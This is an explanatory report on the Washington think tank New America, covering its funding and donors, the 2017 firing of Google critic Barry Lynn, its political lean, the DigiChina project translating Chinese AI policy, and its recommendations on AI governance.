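# New America's AI policy work and the DigiChina translation project

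## What is New America, who pays for it, and where does it lean?

New America is a think tank in Washington, D.C. Its staff research and argue for policy on education, work, technology, family life, national security and the political system. Ted Halstead, Michael Lind, Sherle Schwenninger and Walter Russell Mead founded it in 1999 as the New America Foundation, which remains its legal name. Artificial intelligence is one of the many subjects it covers. From 2017, New America also housed DigiChina, a project that translates and analyzes Chinese technology policy documents and has since moved to Stanford University.

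In 2013, New America had about 140 staff and fellows and an annual budget of $20 million, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly. Its spending has roughly doubled since. In its 2024 *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, New America reported revenue of $37.2 million, expenses of $41.3 million and 196 employees. The $4.1 million shortfall followed a surplus of about $6 million in 2023, and New America ended 2024 with net assets of $52.3 million, more than a year's spending. It spent $5.6 million on technology policy programs, about a quarter of what it spent on domestic policy programs, which include education.

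Halstead ran the organization until 2007, and Steve Coll, a former managing editor of the Washington Post, ran it until 2013. Anne-Marie Slaughter, a Princeton professor who had directed policy planning at the State Department under Hillary Clinton, was chief executive from September 2013 to June 2026. LSE had announced her next post that April in *Anne-Marie Slaughter appointed new Dean of the School of Public Policy* (2026). She remains a senior advisor to New America, according to Princeton University's *Anne-Marie Slaughter*. Paul Butler took over as interim chief executive. He had joined as president in February 2021 from the consultancy sparks & honey, where he was chief operating officer (New America, 2021).

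New America is organized into programs, each with its own staff, funders and publications. Cohen (2018), in *Has the New America Foundation Lost its Way?*, interviewed more than three dozen current and former staff for Washingtonian magazine, many of them anonymously, and traced this arrangement to the founders. They wanted New America to resemble the lean internet companies of the period, so program directors raised their own money and passed a fraction of it to the central organization. New America's archived website lists 16 programs, including Political Reform and the Better Life Lab, which works on gender and family policy.

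Most of New America's writing on AI governance comes from its Technology and Democracy programs. The best known, the Open Technology Institute (OTI), works on internet policy, privacy and platform accountability. Planetary Politics, an initiative on global governance, writes about AI and poorer countries, and the Future of Work and Innovation Economy Initiative studies AI, job training and community colleges. The programs publish reports and shorter policy papers, file comments with government agencies, testify and hold events. In May 2026 alone, New America scheduled a session on the Trump administration's approach to AI literacy and a four-day workshop on a "third path" for AI. A report from any of these programs is best read as the view of the people who signed it, because New America's programs have openly contradicted one another. In 2012, by Cohen's account, one program pressed Congress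 for more infrastructure spending while Fix the Debt, a campaign also housed at New America, called for cuts to Medicare and Social Security.

### The donor list

New America publishes the names of its donors, sorted by size of gift. The table lists the technology and telecom companies named in New America's *Our Funders*, and Longview Philanthropy, a grantmaker concerned with catastrophic risks, including those from AI.

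| Band, 2026 list | Technology and telecom companies, and Longview | Some of the other donors |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 or more | Google | Gates, Ford, Hewlett and MacArthur foundations; Open Society Foundations; Walton Family Foundation; JPMorgan Chase |
| $250,000–$999,999 | Amazon; Longview Philanthropy | Pew Charitable Trusts; Kresge Foundation; Smith Richardson Foundation |
| $100,000–$249,999 | Charter Communications | Northrop Grumman; Rockefeller Brothers Fund |
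| $50,000–$99,999 | Apple; Meta; Comcast | Omidyar Network; Embassy of Japan |
| $25,000–$49,999 | Qualcomm | Doris Duke Charitable Foundation; the US Air Force's Air University |
| $10,000–$24,999 | Anthropic | Rockefeller Foundation; Public Citizen |

Most of the 27 donors in the top band are foundations. Google and JPMorgan Chase are the only companies listed under their own names, although a few of the foundations have corporate names. OpenAI and Microsoft are absent. The top band has no ceiling, so Google's gift could be $1 million or several times that, and readers cannot work out from the page what share of the budget comes from the technology industry. Cohen reported that all corporate money made up 5 percent of revenue in 2014, 12 percent in 2016 and 8 percent in 2017.

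The period the list covers is also unclear. New America titles the page "2026 Donors and Partners" but gives no dates, and the page was already online in April 2026, so it can hardly be a full count of that year's gifts. If every donor of $1,000 or more gave only the minimum for its band, the total would be about $35.6 million. That is more than the $33.8 million in contributions and grants that New America reported for 2024, but less than the $44.9 million for 2023. The MacArthur Foundation is in the top band, although its 2025 grants to New America average a little under $1 million a year over their terms. Both calculations suggest, but do not prove, that the list counts multi-year awards in full.

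The larger gap in New America's funding disclosures is what the money was for. They show that Amazon gave at least $250,000, but not whether it went to OTI, an education program or rent. The big foundations' own grant records fill in some of this. In March 2025, the Ford Foundation approved $250,000 for New America's International Security Program, to run from February 2025 to January 2026. Ford gave the grant a broad policy direction, tying it to "inclusive U.S.-China policy solutions" and a vision for American data governance that would support an open, secure and privacy-protecting internet. The grant is only part of Ford's giving, since Ford is listed in the band that starts at $1 million.

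Other grants to New America have fewer restrictions. MacArthur Foundation's *New America Foundation* records a 2025 grant of $1.7 million over two years as "flexible support" for the Technology and Democracy programs, and describes governing AI in the public interest as central to their work. Hewlett Foundation's *New America* records $500,000 in 2019 for general operations, not tied to any program. Cohen found that New America, which had no endowment, raised money for particular projects far more easily than money it could spend as it liked.

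In the gift guidelines in its *Policies and Procedures*, New America promises to name each donor and the level of support, keep control of all editorial and personnel decisions, and refuse money offered in return for influence over findings. The current donor list meets the disclosure promise as written, but it gives less detail than New America published in 2018, when, according to Cohen, it listed a dollar amount and a purpose for each donor. New America had adopted that practice after a very public quarrel over its largest technology funder.

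### Google and the Open Markets team

Eric Schmidt was on New America's board from the beginning, when he was chief executive of the software company Novell. By 2013 he chaired the board and was also executive chairman of Google, according to Higher Ed Dive's report on Slaughter's appointment. By 2017 he was New America's chairman emeritus and chaired Alphabet, Google's parent company. Google and Schmidt's family foundation had by then together given New America $21 million, according to The Intercept (2017).

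Barry Lynn directed Open Markets, a New America program that studied monopoly power and had become a prominent critic of the big technology companies. The first clash came in June 2016, when Lynn organized a conference at which Senator Elizabeth Warren was to speak on corporate concentration. Slaughter was about to meet Google's chief lobbyist and wanted to know why nobody had warned the company. She wrote to Lynn that New America was trying to expand its relationship with Google, and told him to "just THINK" how he was imperiling funding for others. In a reply obtained by The Intercept, Lynn said he had told colleagues in advance and had even asked OTI to co-sponsor the event, which it declined to do. He added that alerting outside companies to events had never been standard practice, and that this one was publicly announced anyway. The conference went ahead.

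A year later, on June 27, 2017, the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion, about $2.7 billion, for favoring its own shopping service in search results. Lynn's team posted a statement of some 150 words that began by congratulating the competition commissioner, Margrethe Vestager, as quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *Academic Dismissed From Think Tank After Criticizing Megadonor Google*. It also urged American enforcers to separate ownership of a network from ownership of the products sold on it. Schmidt let Slaughter know he was unhappy, by email according to Farrell's *A liberal think tank has just pushed out an employee*, but by phone according to Cohen. The statement temporarily disappeared from New America's website.

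On June 29 Slaughter told Lynn that Open Markets would have to separate from New America. He had two months to turn the program, with its eight full-time employees, into its own organization, and she proposed that both sides agree on how to explain the split. Lynn instead went to the press, and on August 30 the New York Times published Kenneth Vogel's report that the think tank had ousted a critic of its own funder. New America fired Lynn the same day.

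Slaughter (2017), in *New America's Response to the New York Times*, denied that Google had lobbied for the expulsion and blamed Lynn's "repeated refusal to adhere to New America's standards of openness and institutional collegiality." In the original statement, quoted in Hackett (2017), *Google-Funded Think Tank Disputes Why It Booted Antitrust Crusader*, she wrote that the Times "alleges" that Google lobbied New America, and called that "claim" absolutely false. The next day New America changed "alleges" to "implies" and "claim" to "implication." Slaughter's tweets had already shifted within hours, from calling the story false to calling its facts largely right and its interpretation wrong. New America (2017) also released three of her emails to Lynn for context, but left out his side of the exchange.

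The internal protest came mainly from the fellows, the writers and scholars whose work New America supports. Twenty-five current and former fellows wrote to the board on September 2 asking for assurance that the institution's work was independent, according to The Hill's *Think tank's fellows lash out over firing of Google critic*. Benton Institute's *Google critic's firing sparks backlash within New America ranks* names George Packer, Nikole Hannah-Jones and Patrick Radden Keefe among the signatories. Keefe joined New America's board in 2024. The board backed Slaughter. Its co-chair, Jonathan Soros, told staff that neither Google nor Schmidt had tried to interfere or threatened funding, according to Benton Institute's *New America Chair Says Google Didn't Prompt Critic's Ouster*.

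Both sides agree on most of the events but disagree about Slaughter's motive. A Google spokesperson, quoted in The Intercept's *Google-Funded Think Tank Fired Google Critics After They Dared Criticize Google* (2017), would not deny that Schmidt was displeased, but said that he never threatened to cut off money and that the company had no part in closing the program. Lynn wrote to Slaughter at the time that he understood the reason to be Google's reaction to the statement. She replied that it was not, and that his conduct had troubled his colleagues for over a year. The published emails are between Lynn and Slaughter, so they do not establish what Schmidt said to her or what he expected to happen.

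They do show that in 2016 the head of New America was judging a program's work partly by its effect on a donor, and said so in writing. The offense she named in 2017 was failing to give notice when one program's work affects others, which is hard to separate from money at an institution whose programs share funders. Slaughter made that link herself at a staff meeting that September, where, according to Cohen's description of a recording, she argued that basic courtesy meant giving donors a "heads-up" about bad news. Google may well have asked for nothing, but a donor does not need to ask when the chief executive already fears displeasing it.

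The budget was also under pressure, and going into 2017 New America was privately forecasting an $11 million fall in its net assets. Cohen also describes an earlier case, in which the head of a battery company discussed a possible donation with Slaughter and complained to her about a fellow who was investigating the firm. Slaughter took the complaints to the fellow's editor, and later apologized to him.

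The board then hired a consultant, Jon Huggett, who interviewed nearly 40 people connected with New America. Most of the employees he interviewed were confident of its intellectual independence and did not attribute Lynn's departure to funders. Their answers are some evidence of independence, but they show only what colleagues believed, and the board was paying Huggett. He also found that morale was badly damaged, and one founder told him that money, not mission, drove the organization. An internal committee under Kevin Carey, who now heads New America's education and work programs, introduced the fuller donor disclosure. New America decided against a formal policy on whether staff must warn donors about unwelcome work.

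Lynn's team left and became the Open Markets Institute, an independent nonprofit that he leads. Google said at the time that it would keep funding New America, and Google is on the 2026 list of funders.

### The "radical center" and the labels

In 1999, Halstead argued that Washington's think tanks were too partisan and too close to their donors, and said New America would occupy what he called the radical center. *The Radical Center*, his 2001 book with Lind, argued that the country was ready for a realignment around centrist policies. The founders leaned toward economic populism and distrusted the status quo, and they did not mean a compromise between the parties. They wanted people neither party would take in. Phil Longman, who worked there for 18 years and left with Lynn, described the aim as "a welcoming place for intellectual misfits."

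The arrangement was hard to fund. Most of Fix the Debt's donors were Republicans, and the campaign made Bernard Schwartz, a liberal board member who paid for the economic growth program and nearly all of the fellowships, uncomfortable enough to cut his ties. Fix the Debt later left too. A donor's objection to one program had therefore put others at risk before the Google affair, and that earlier objection came from the left.

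New America calls itself "nonpartisan" in its *Press Room*. The Hewlett Foundation uses the same word in its grant record, as did Princeton Alumni Weekly in 2013. Reporters and commentators more often place it on the left. Hackett, writing in Fortune, called it "left-leaning"; Farrell, a political scientist, called it "liberal-leaning"; and the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that tracks nonprofits, calls it "left-of-center." The Washington Post has used both "left-leaning" and "nonpartisan."

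New America is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which bars it from supporting candidates or parties. Its own rules are stricter: staff may brief campaigns only on terms open to every campaign, and may not appear in public as a candidate's surrogate. An organization can follow these rules and still employ mostly people of one outlook, so the Post was not contradicting itself.

The evidence from Slaughter's years suggests that New America leans left. More than a dozen former Obama appointees had joined by 2018, and a right-leaning researcher who left in 2017 told Cohen that tolerance for views outside the "Obama-coalition thing" had gone. In 2016 WikiLeaks published emails in which Slaughter tried to persuade a New York Times columnist that the controversy over Hillary Clinton's private email was overblown, then forwarded the exchange to three of Clinton's senior advisers.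 She had told the columnist that she was acting on her own initiative, because her position ruled out working directly with the campaign. Peter Bergen, a vice president then and now, rejected the idea that New America was a government in waiting. The donors are more politically mixed than the staff. The 2026 list includes both the Open Society Foundations and the Smith Richardson Foundation, a long-standing funder of conservative policy research.

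## What did DigiChina do, and why did it move to Stanford?

The Chinese government publishes plans, draft regulations and leaders' speeches on AI that foreign companies and governments have to respond to, but few of the people responding can read them. In the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Q&A with Graham Webster of the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance*, an interview from before the 2020 US election, DigiChina's editor in chief said that people in Washington often described China's technology policy as all secret, when much of it was open to anyone who read Chinese.

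DigiChina started informally in 2017 among people at universities, think tanks and consultancies who already followed these documents for their own work. They approached New America, and its Cybersecurity Initiative took on the project. Rogier Creemers, a China scholar at Leiden University in the Netherlands, co-founded DigiChina, and Webster, then at Yale Law School's China Center, coordinated it. By 2020 more than 40 people had contributed to more than 80 translations and analyses. Other institutions in effect paid for part of this work, since their employees contributed the time.

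The translators work from the official Chinese text, put their own additions in square brackets and explain obscure terms in notes. Webster usually edits. *Translation*, by Triolo and Kania, translates the industry ministry's AI action plan for 2018–2020 and links to the ministry's Chinese text. Four people translated a 2023 draft regulation, and Webster edited it, consulting a separate version by China Law Translate. The Chinese original appears below the English so that people who read both languages can check any line. DigiChina also runs a forum on major documents, in which invited specialists each write a few paragraphs of comment.

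DigiChina edits some texts less carefully than others. Its *Translation* (2023) of a model AI law by Chinese scholars is a guest contribution organized by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety group, and has a note at the top saying that DigiChina had not edited it for accuracy.

### The 2017 AI plan

On July 20, 2017, China's cabinet, the State Council, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Twelve days later, Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017) published the whole plan in English as *Full Translation*. The other two translators were Paul Triolo of the consultancy Eurasia Group and Elsa Kania, who studies the Chinese military. The State Council set targets for three dates, including minimum sizes for the AI industry in renminbi (RMB). A trillion RMB was then worth roughly $150 billion.

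| Year | General aim | Core AI industry | Related industries | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep up with the world's advanced level | 150 billion RMB | 1 trillion RMB | First ethical norms and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory; lead the world in some technologies | 400 billion RMB | 5 trillion RMB | First AI laws; ability to assess and control AI security |
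| 2030 | Become the world's primary AI innovation center | 1 trillion RMB | 10 trillion RMB | A more complete system of laws, ethics and policy |

Short summaries, such as China Justice Observer (2017), tend to give only the three dates and a line on each. In the full text, the State Council was less confident. It conceded that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few top researchers, although it ranked second in the world in papers and patents. The State Council also wanted companies, more than ministries, to choose the technical approaches. In *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, Triolo and Goodrich (2018) called the 2030 goal "attention-grabbing" but pointed out that Chinese tech giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets. In their account, the state was backing an effort that companies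 had begun.

Summaries also leave out the plan's passages on domestic control. The State Council wanted AI to "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner," and called AI's role in maintaining social stability irreplaceable. The plan lists video analysis, biometric identification and police products among the things to develop. A separate section calls for closer exchange between civilian and military research, with AI supporting command decisions, defense equipment and "military deduction," a literal rendering of a Chinese term for war-gaming. The plan also commits to protecting privacy, holding designers accountable and punishing the abuse of data. A reader could quote it to argue either that China is building a surveillance state or that it takes regulation seriously, so it helps to have the whole document.

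The English translation still shows signs of haste, including the phrase "military deduction" and the typo "rain-inspired sensing" for "brain-inspired sensing." In October 2018, Webster changed "Next Generation" in the title to "New Generation" to match DigiChina's other work, but he did not change the rest of the translation.

### Safety or security?

The very common word *anquan* (安全) causes more trouble than any of these slips because it can mean either "safety" or "security." In English, AI safety usually refers to preventing accidental harm or a loss of human control, while security suggests protecting against attackers or protecting the state.

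China's April 2023 draft regulation on generative AI shows how much the choice can matter. Article 6 would require a company to submit an *anquan* assessment before offering a generative AI service to the public. An American official who read "safety assessment" might imagine tests for dangerous capabilities. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), in *Translation*, wrote "security assessment," and the rest of Article 6 supports that choice. The procedure comes from existing rules for online services with "public opinion properties or social mobilization capacity," so at least part of the regulator's concern is political.

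In other settings, "safety" is clearly the right translation of *anquan*. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) discusses a consortium of Chinese institutions that presented itself as the counterpart of the British and American AI safety institutes. The intended meaning was clear, but *anquan* already had a history in Chinese policy. One member of the consortium, the government think tank CAICT, had published a framework for AI *anquan* in 2018, before today's AI safety community took shape, and the balance between *anquan* and development is one of Xi Jinping's core messages. Foreign diplomats who read a Chinese commitment to "AI safety" could easily overestimate how much the two sides agree on.

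Translators have not settled on either "safety" or "security." Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used "security" in most of its translation of the *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)*. For a later standard on generative AI, CSET mostly used "safety," even though the Chinese authors' own English title has "security." DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2025) quotes Xi as wanting AI to be "safe/secure," which leaves the choice to the reader.

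### The generative AI measures, from draft to final text

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, released that draft on April 11, 2023, while Chinese companies were rushing to build rivals to ChatGPT. DigiChina sent its translation to newsletter subscribers the next day, four weeks before the comment period closed.

The draft made providers responsible for everything their systems generated, even when another company had built its own product on top of them. Output had to be "true and accurate" and reflect "Socialist Core Values." Providers also had to ensure that their training data was accurate and objective, collect users' real identities and refrain from profiling them. If a system produced forbidden content, they had three months to stop it from happening again, for instance by retraining the model. Where no other law set a penalty, the draft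 capped fines at 100,000 yuan, about $15,000, but the regulator could also order a service to shut down.

Ten contributors assessed the draft in DigiChina's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?* Helen Toner of CSET, who then sat on OpenAI's board, expected the training data requirements to do the most damage, because Chinese developers would struggle to assemble datasets large enough to keep pace with foreign competitors. Kimball Chen, a student editor, objected that language models learn patterns and are not trained to tell true from false. Triolo thought the censors faced a new kind of problem because keyword filtering does not work on chatbots, and he doubted that the CAC had the technical skill to supervise them.

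Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment asked why the CAC needed another regulation when its rules on "deep synthesis," or AI-generated media, were only a few months old and covered almost exactly the same applications. By his account, officials had written those rules with deepfakes in mind, and then ChatGPT made text more urgent. The CAC could respond quickly because it reused tools from earlier regulations, such as a filing system in which companies disclose how they trained their algorithms. Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, call the resulting regulation China's first binding one on generative AI, but on Sheehan's reading the deep synthesis rules were arguably first.

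The CAC and six other regulators issued the final measures on July 10, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023), and they took effect on August 15. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) called the three-month turnaround unusually quick. The regulators dropped or softened several of the hardest demands. Cooley's *China issues measures on generative artificial intelligence services* (2023) lists the restriction on profiling and the real-identity requirement among the deletions. The regulators also eased their expectations about the accuracy of training data, according to Hogan Lovells' *China finalizes generative AI regulation*. They added a line giving "equal importance to development and security," quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *China's Cyberspace Administration Releases "Interim" Rules Regulating the Use of Generative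 AI* (2023).

Anyone who read only the April translation would therefore think Chinese AI law was stricter than the version that took effect. The forum had correctly identified training data as a contentious issue, but Toner's forecast was about a rule that regulators then relaxed, and Chinese developers kept competing. In July 2026, Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* on that month's World AI Conference in Shanghai that Chinese models were approaching the frontier.

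### Mapping the split between two technology sectors

DigiChina also published its own research. *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (Luo, Sacks and colleagues, August 2020) tried to establish how far the two countries had already cut their technological ties. It lists Chinese and American government actions side by side, sorted by type, such as trade controls, data, supply chain reviews and investment. Under data, for example, it lists a Chinese rule that online maps of China must run on servers inside the country, and the U.S. Interior Department's decision to ground its drones because of Chinese-made parts.

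The comparison showed that American measures tended to target China specifically, while Chinese measures, apart from direct retaliation, mostly aimed at security in general or at building up domestic industry. Both governments were tightening export controls and scrutinizing data flows and suppliers, and both seemed to fear depending on technology that the other could exploit. Luo and colleagues also judged that some policies on each side were poorly suited to their stated goals and did considerable damage to research and industry.

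A list of measures is not enough to support that last judgment. The columns also mix laws in force with drafts, bills and public statements. One Chinese entry is a blacklist of foreign companies that the government had not yet activated, and one American entry is a request by two senators for an investigation of Zoom. Readers can use the paper to see what kinds of action each government was taking or considering, but not to measure how far the separation had gone. The paper discloses that two of its four authors worked for the law firm Covington & Burling and for the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association whose members sell across borders.

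### The move to Stanford

By the time that paper appeared, DigiChina described itself as based at Stanford, although its translations still appeared on New America's website. The handover took more than two years. On June 6, 2019, New America (2019) announced that it would run DigiChina jointly with Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance (GTG). GTG opened the same day as part of Stanford's new Cyber Policy Center. Ian Wallace, the director of New America's Cybersecurity Initiative, said that for DigiChina "to achieve its potential we needed a university partner."

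He did not explain what a university could do for the project that a think tank could not. Webster later pointed to Stanford's strength in Chinese studies and its place at the center of the technology industry. Students have since joined DigiChina as editors. All new work appeared at Stanford from March 2021, and the archive back to 2017 moved there that October. New America said in a notice that month that any revisions would be made only to the Stanford versions. A CSET translation of Chinese government guidelines on language models still links to New America's copy of a DigiChina entry on the slogan "cyber powerhouse." Samm Sacks, a co-author of the decoupling paper, is still a senior fellow at New America and reported from the Shanghai conference for DigiChina in 2026.

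Outside grants funded DigiChina at both New America and Stanford. The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Initiative, a joint effort of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab, provided early support. The Ford Foundation, also a large donor to New America, then made a grant that Webster said would "keep the lights on for two years." DigiChina still names Ford as its major funder.

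GTG has also moved within Stanford. It is part of the Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies, and The Wire China's *Graham Webster* now places it in the Center for International Security and Cooperation.

### Fewer translations, more commentary

DigiChina publishes less than it used to. It published more than 80 pieces in roughly its first three years. DigiChina's and Reletter's archives of the newsletter *DigiChina Update* show six issues in 2023, two in 2024 and four in 2025. The newsletter omits some work, such as a March 2026 forum on China's new Five-Year Plan, but the website would have to add many times more than the newsletter shows to match the old pace.

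DigiChina's work has also changed. Its main publication of late 2025 was a policy brief on China's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In spring 2025, its *Forum* on the Politburo session where Xi spoke about AI relied on a translation by Ben Murphy of CSET. CSET's *Translation Snapshot* shows that CSET also translates China's standards for generative AI, so DigiChina has less need to do everything itself.

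The recent forums still depend on close reading. In March 2026, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI in the new Five-Year Plan, against six in the previous one. In July, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies noticed that Xi had spoken in Shanghai of *shikong*, "loss of control," the first time he was known to have referred to that risk specifically from AI. Chinese officials had long wanted AI to be *kekong*, "controllable," but that word can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She was not convinced that the new word showed concern about AI systems pursuing their own goals.

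Other researchers have used the translations. The US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute has republished the 2017 AI plan, and its *In Their Own Words* describes DigiChina as "of great use to the China research community." It also links to nine other translations. Five of these are drafts (four regulations and an industry pledge), and the only national law is the Cybersecurity Law. The number of drafts is a weakness. A draft gives foreigners early warning, but it can be a poor guide to the final rule, as happened with the generative AI measures, so readers have to check what happened next.

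Even a final text may not be enough to predict what officials will do. In July 2021 the CAC opened its first cybersecurity review, of the ride-hailing company DiDi, two days after DiDi raised $4.4 billion by listing in New York. As Luo and colleagues had summarized the review rules a year earlier, they covered purchases by operators of critical infrastructure, so a careful reader would probably not have expected a review of DiDi. DigiChina's contributors acknowledge that the texts leave such questions open. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) on the Five-Year Plan, Murphy called the plan "long on aspirations and short on specifics," and asked who would decide which companies get the scientific data promised in it.

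Machine translation can now produce a readable English version of almost any Chinese document quickly and cheaply. Sinocism, a widely read newsletter on China, credits ChatGPT with translating Li's *Strengthening Translation Capacity in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and itself only with editing the translation. *Automated evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek preserved meaning well, but that every model tested translated cultural details, classical references and figurative expressions less well. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models probably do better. A current model can also explain the two senses of *anquan* to anyone who asks, but someone reading a fluent translation that uses "safety" throughout has no reason to ask. In the 2020 interview, Webster was already planning background entries on Chinese institutions, legal concepts and phrases, and such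 explanations now make up much of what DigiChina publishes.

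## How does New America think AI should be governed?

New America has no single policy on AI, but writers in its Technology and Democracy programs and at Planetary Politics fear that a few companies and countries will control AI and everyone else will have to accept the results. They agree less about rules, since those who write for federal policymakers want to keep safeguards, while those who write about city governments and poorer countries often warn that safeguards can be an obstacle.

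### Safeguards as a selling point

In January 2025 President Trump ordered an AI Action Plan, on the premise that Joe Biden's AI policies had held American companies back. The government asked for public comment, and New America's Technology and Democracy programs replied on March 15 with eight recommendations (New America, 2025).

| Recommendation | What it would involve |
|---|---|
| Base AI standards on democratic values | Judge AI systems by whether they give users more power and choice, as well as by technical performance |
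| Fund federal testing | Give the standards agency NIST and its AI Safety Institute enough money and staff |
| Make the National AI Research Resource permanent | Keep a pilot program that lets researchers and smaller firms use costly computing infrastructure |
| Keep the rules for federal agencies | Publish how agencies use AI, and protect people whose rights or safety it affects |
| Invest in American open models | Promote them abroad and avoid heavy export controls on them |
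| Involve universities and civil society | Encourage companies to develop and evaluate AI with local institutions |
| Set up an international monitoring network | Track new capabilities and their effects in rich and poor economies |
| Help developing countries work with one another | Connect technology hubs across regions and support locally controlled development |

Most of the list rests on the argument that people will not adopt AI unless they trust it, and will not trust it unless someone has tested it for safety, accuracy and bias. Rules that maintain this testing would therefore help American companies win customers at home and abroad. New America borrowed a comparison of AI with bridges, medicine and food, which people rely on because others assess them rigorously. It also reminded the administration that an order from Trump's first term had told agencies that acceptance of AI would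 depend heavily on public trust.

New America offered little evidence for this argument, though it suited its readers. The comments contain no figures on whether tested products sell better or how many people avoid AI because they distrust it. Some later figures count against the argument. In April 2026, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* attributes the rise of Chinese models to low prices and demand for capable open models. Developers who choose on price are clearly not waiting for NIST, although a hospital or welfare office might be more careful.

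The same figures support New America's case for open models. OTI had described the benefits of open models in a November 2024 report by Prem Trivedi and Nat Meysenburg. In the comments, New America argued that outsiders can check such models for bias and security flaws, and that if China gives away good models and America does not, the world may build on China's. One objection is that nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. New America's answer was to keep gathering evidence on "marginal risks," meaning the harm that open models add to what people could already do with other tools. That is a sensible test, but New America did not say how much added risk would justify a restriction.

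New America's most specific recommendation concerned federal agencies. In March 2024 the White House budget office had told agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses and to follow minimum practices wherever AI affects people's rights or safety, such as in software that screens mortgage applications or monitors children in school. New America wanted to keep both requirements, which it traced to Trump's first term. It thought them more urgent now that the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, was applying AI to Americans' sensitive data.

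Critics of AI regulation worry that it burdens innovators, above all when every state has its own rules. Even the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025) concedes that a federal law overriding the states' would in principle give developers consistent rules and simpler compliance. The European Union has delayed its AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. New America's comments mostly avoid this objection because they take no position on state laws, and none of their eight recommendations would require private developers to get a license or pass a test before releasing a model.

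That restraint weakens the argument from trust, however. If testing produces trust, someone has to make sure that companies test, and New America proposed only to encourage them. The administration has since settled on a largely voluntary approach. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the president's AI accord lets companies define the scope of their own oversight, and New America's comments have much the same gap.

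### AI in city hall

Many state and local officials have the more basic problem of not yet knowing what to do with AI. In *Making AI Work for the Public*, Kleiman, Gordon and Garcia (2025) argue that most governments have aimed too low. The three work at Northeastern, Boston University and Johns Hopkins, and wrote the paper for RethinkAI, a coalition that New America houses and helped to found. The Kresge Foundation, also a New America donor, and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan's philanthropy, paid for the work.

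Kleiman and Garcia interviewed more than 40 people, including mayors, former officials, academics, funders and technologists. They took notes instead of recording so people would speak freely. The team also analyzed state bills, looked at 12 city projects and ran pilots in Boston, New York and San Jose.

States had proposed or passed more than 1,600 AI bills since 2019, 735 of them in the first half of 2025. The paper classed 77 percent as "controlling," meaning they restrict AI or set guardrails on it, and about half of those apply to the government's own use of AI. Many officials described the bills as background noise that did not amount to a strategy. Several missed having the guidance in Biden's 2023 executive order. Cities often lacked the staff to try anything ambitious. One professor wanted to help for free, but city hall had too few staff even to define a project. In the states'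 test programs, employees mostly used AI to draft memos, translate, and summarize rulebooks.

Kleiman and colleagues call this an efficiency trap, in which governments speed up services that residents already distrust. They propose a framework called ALT, for adapt, listen and trust:

- Adapt means planning for the demand that AI creates. If a chatbot makes it easy to request a bulky waste pickup, requests will surge, and a city that has not moved staff and money in advance will end up with longer delays.
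- Listen means using AI to find out what residents need. A city could combine its records of complaints with less orderly material, such as transcripts of public meetings, and give people a route to housing or benefits instead of a page of rules.
- Trust means accountability in both directions. Residents would see how their views affected a decision, communities could control some of their own data, and governments would measure fairness and usefulness alongside speed.

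In the Boston pilot, for example, a neighborhood group in Dorchester thought it depended too heavily on the city for information about its own streets. It worked with the researchers to create On the Porch, a chatbot that draws on 911 calls, service requests, traffic violations, planning documents and transcripts of local meetings. Residents can ask what is happening nearby or raise a concern, and the chatbot responds with a summary and any useful resources. The group now has access to the same data and analysis as city officials, which could make its arguments harder for them to dismiss.

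Kleiman and colleagues do not report how many people used On the Porch, how often it was wrong or whether it changed any of the city's decisions. The other pilots provide even less evidence. The New York team was still building its tool, which analyzes funding proposals from community groups, and San Jose had developed its eviction-prediction software itself. The waste pickup example is hypothetical. The authors make a good case that governments lack direction, but no city has tested ALT as a whole.

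Forty randomly selected residents of Snohomish County, Washington, spent three weekends considering how the county should use AI and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, according to *Assembling in the Age of AI*, New America's announcement of a November 2026 event. The exercise suggests that ordinary residents can agree on a good deal about government AI. Whether it also builds trust will depend on how many of the 35 recommendations the county adopts.

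The city report is in tension with the advice to Washington. Kleiman and colleagues complain that legislators write too many controls and too few "enabling policies," which would let agencies move money and staff as demand changes. New America's federal comments defend controls. The two positions are compatible if the controls are few and clear, which seems to be what the officials who missed Biden's order wanted.

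### The governance divide

Planetary Politics starts with the question of who writes the rules. In December 2023, it worked with the Igarapé Institute, a Brazilian think tank, and the Tech Diplomacy Network on a paper for the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a group of 39 people from government, business, civil society and research. The paper called for "networked" governance, in which many institutions coordinate their work. It also called for a body modeled on Gavi, the alliance that pools money to buy vaccines for poor countries. The new body would do something similar for data, talent and computing power.

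New America's *Networked Governance for Safe and Ethical AI* (2023) states that the UN AI Advisory Body took up some of these recommendations, including the Gavi idea, in its interim report. That report, *UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body Interim Report*, does call for governance that is "agile, networked, flexible." The word "networked" fits New America's account but does not show where the UN's experts got the idea.

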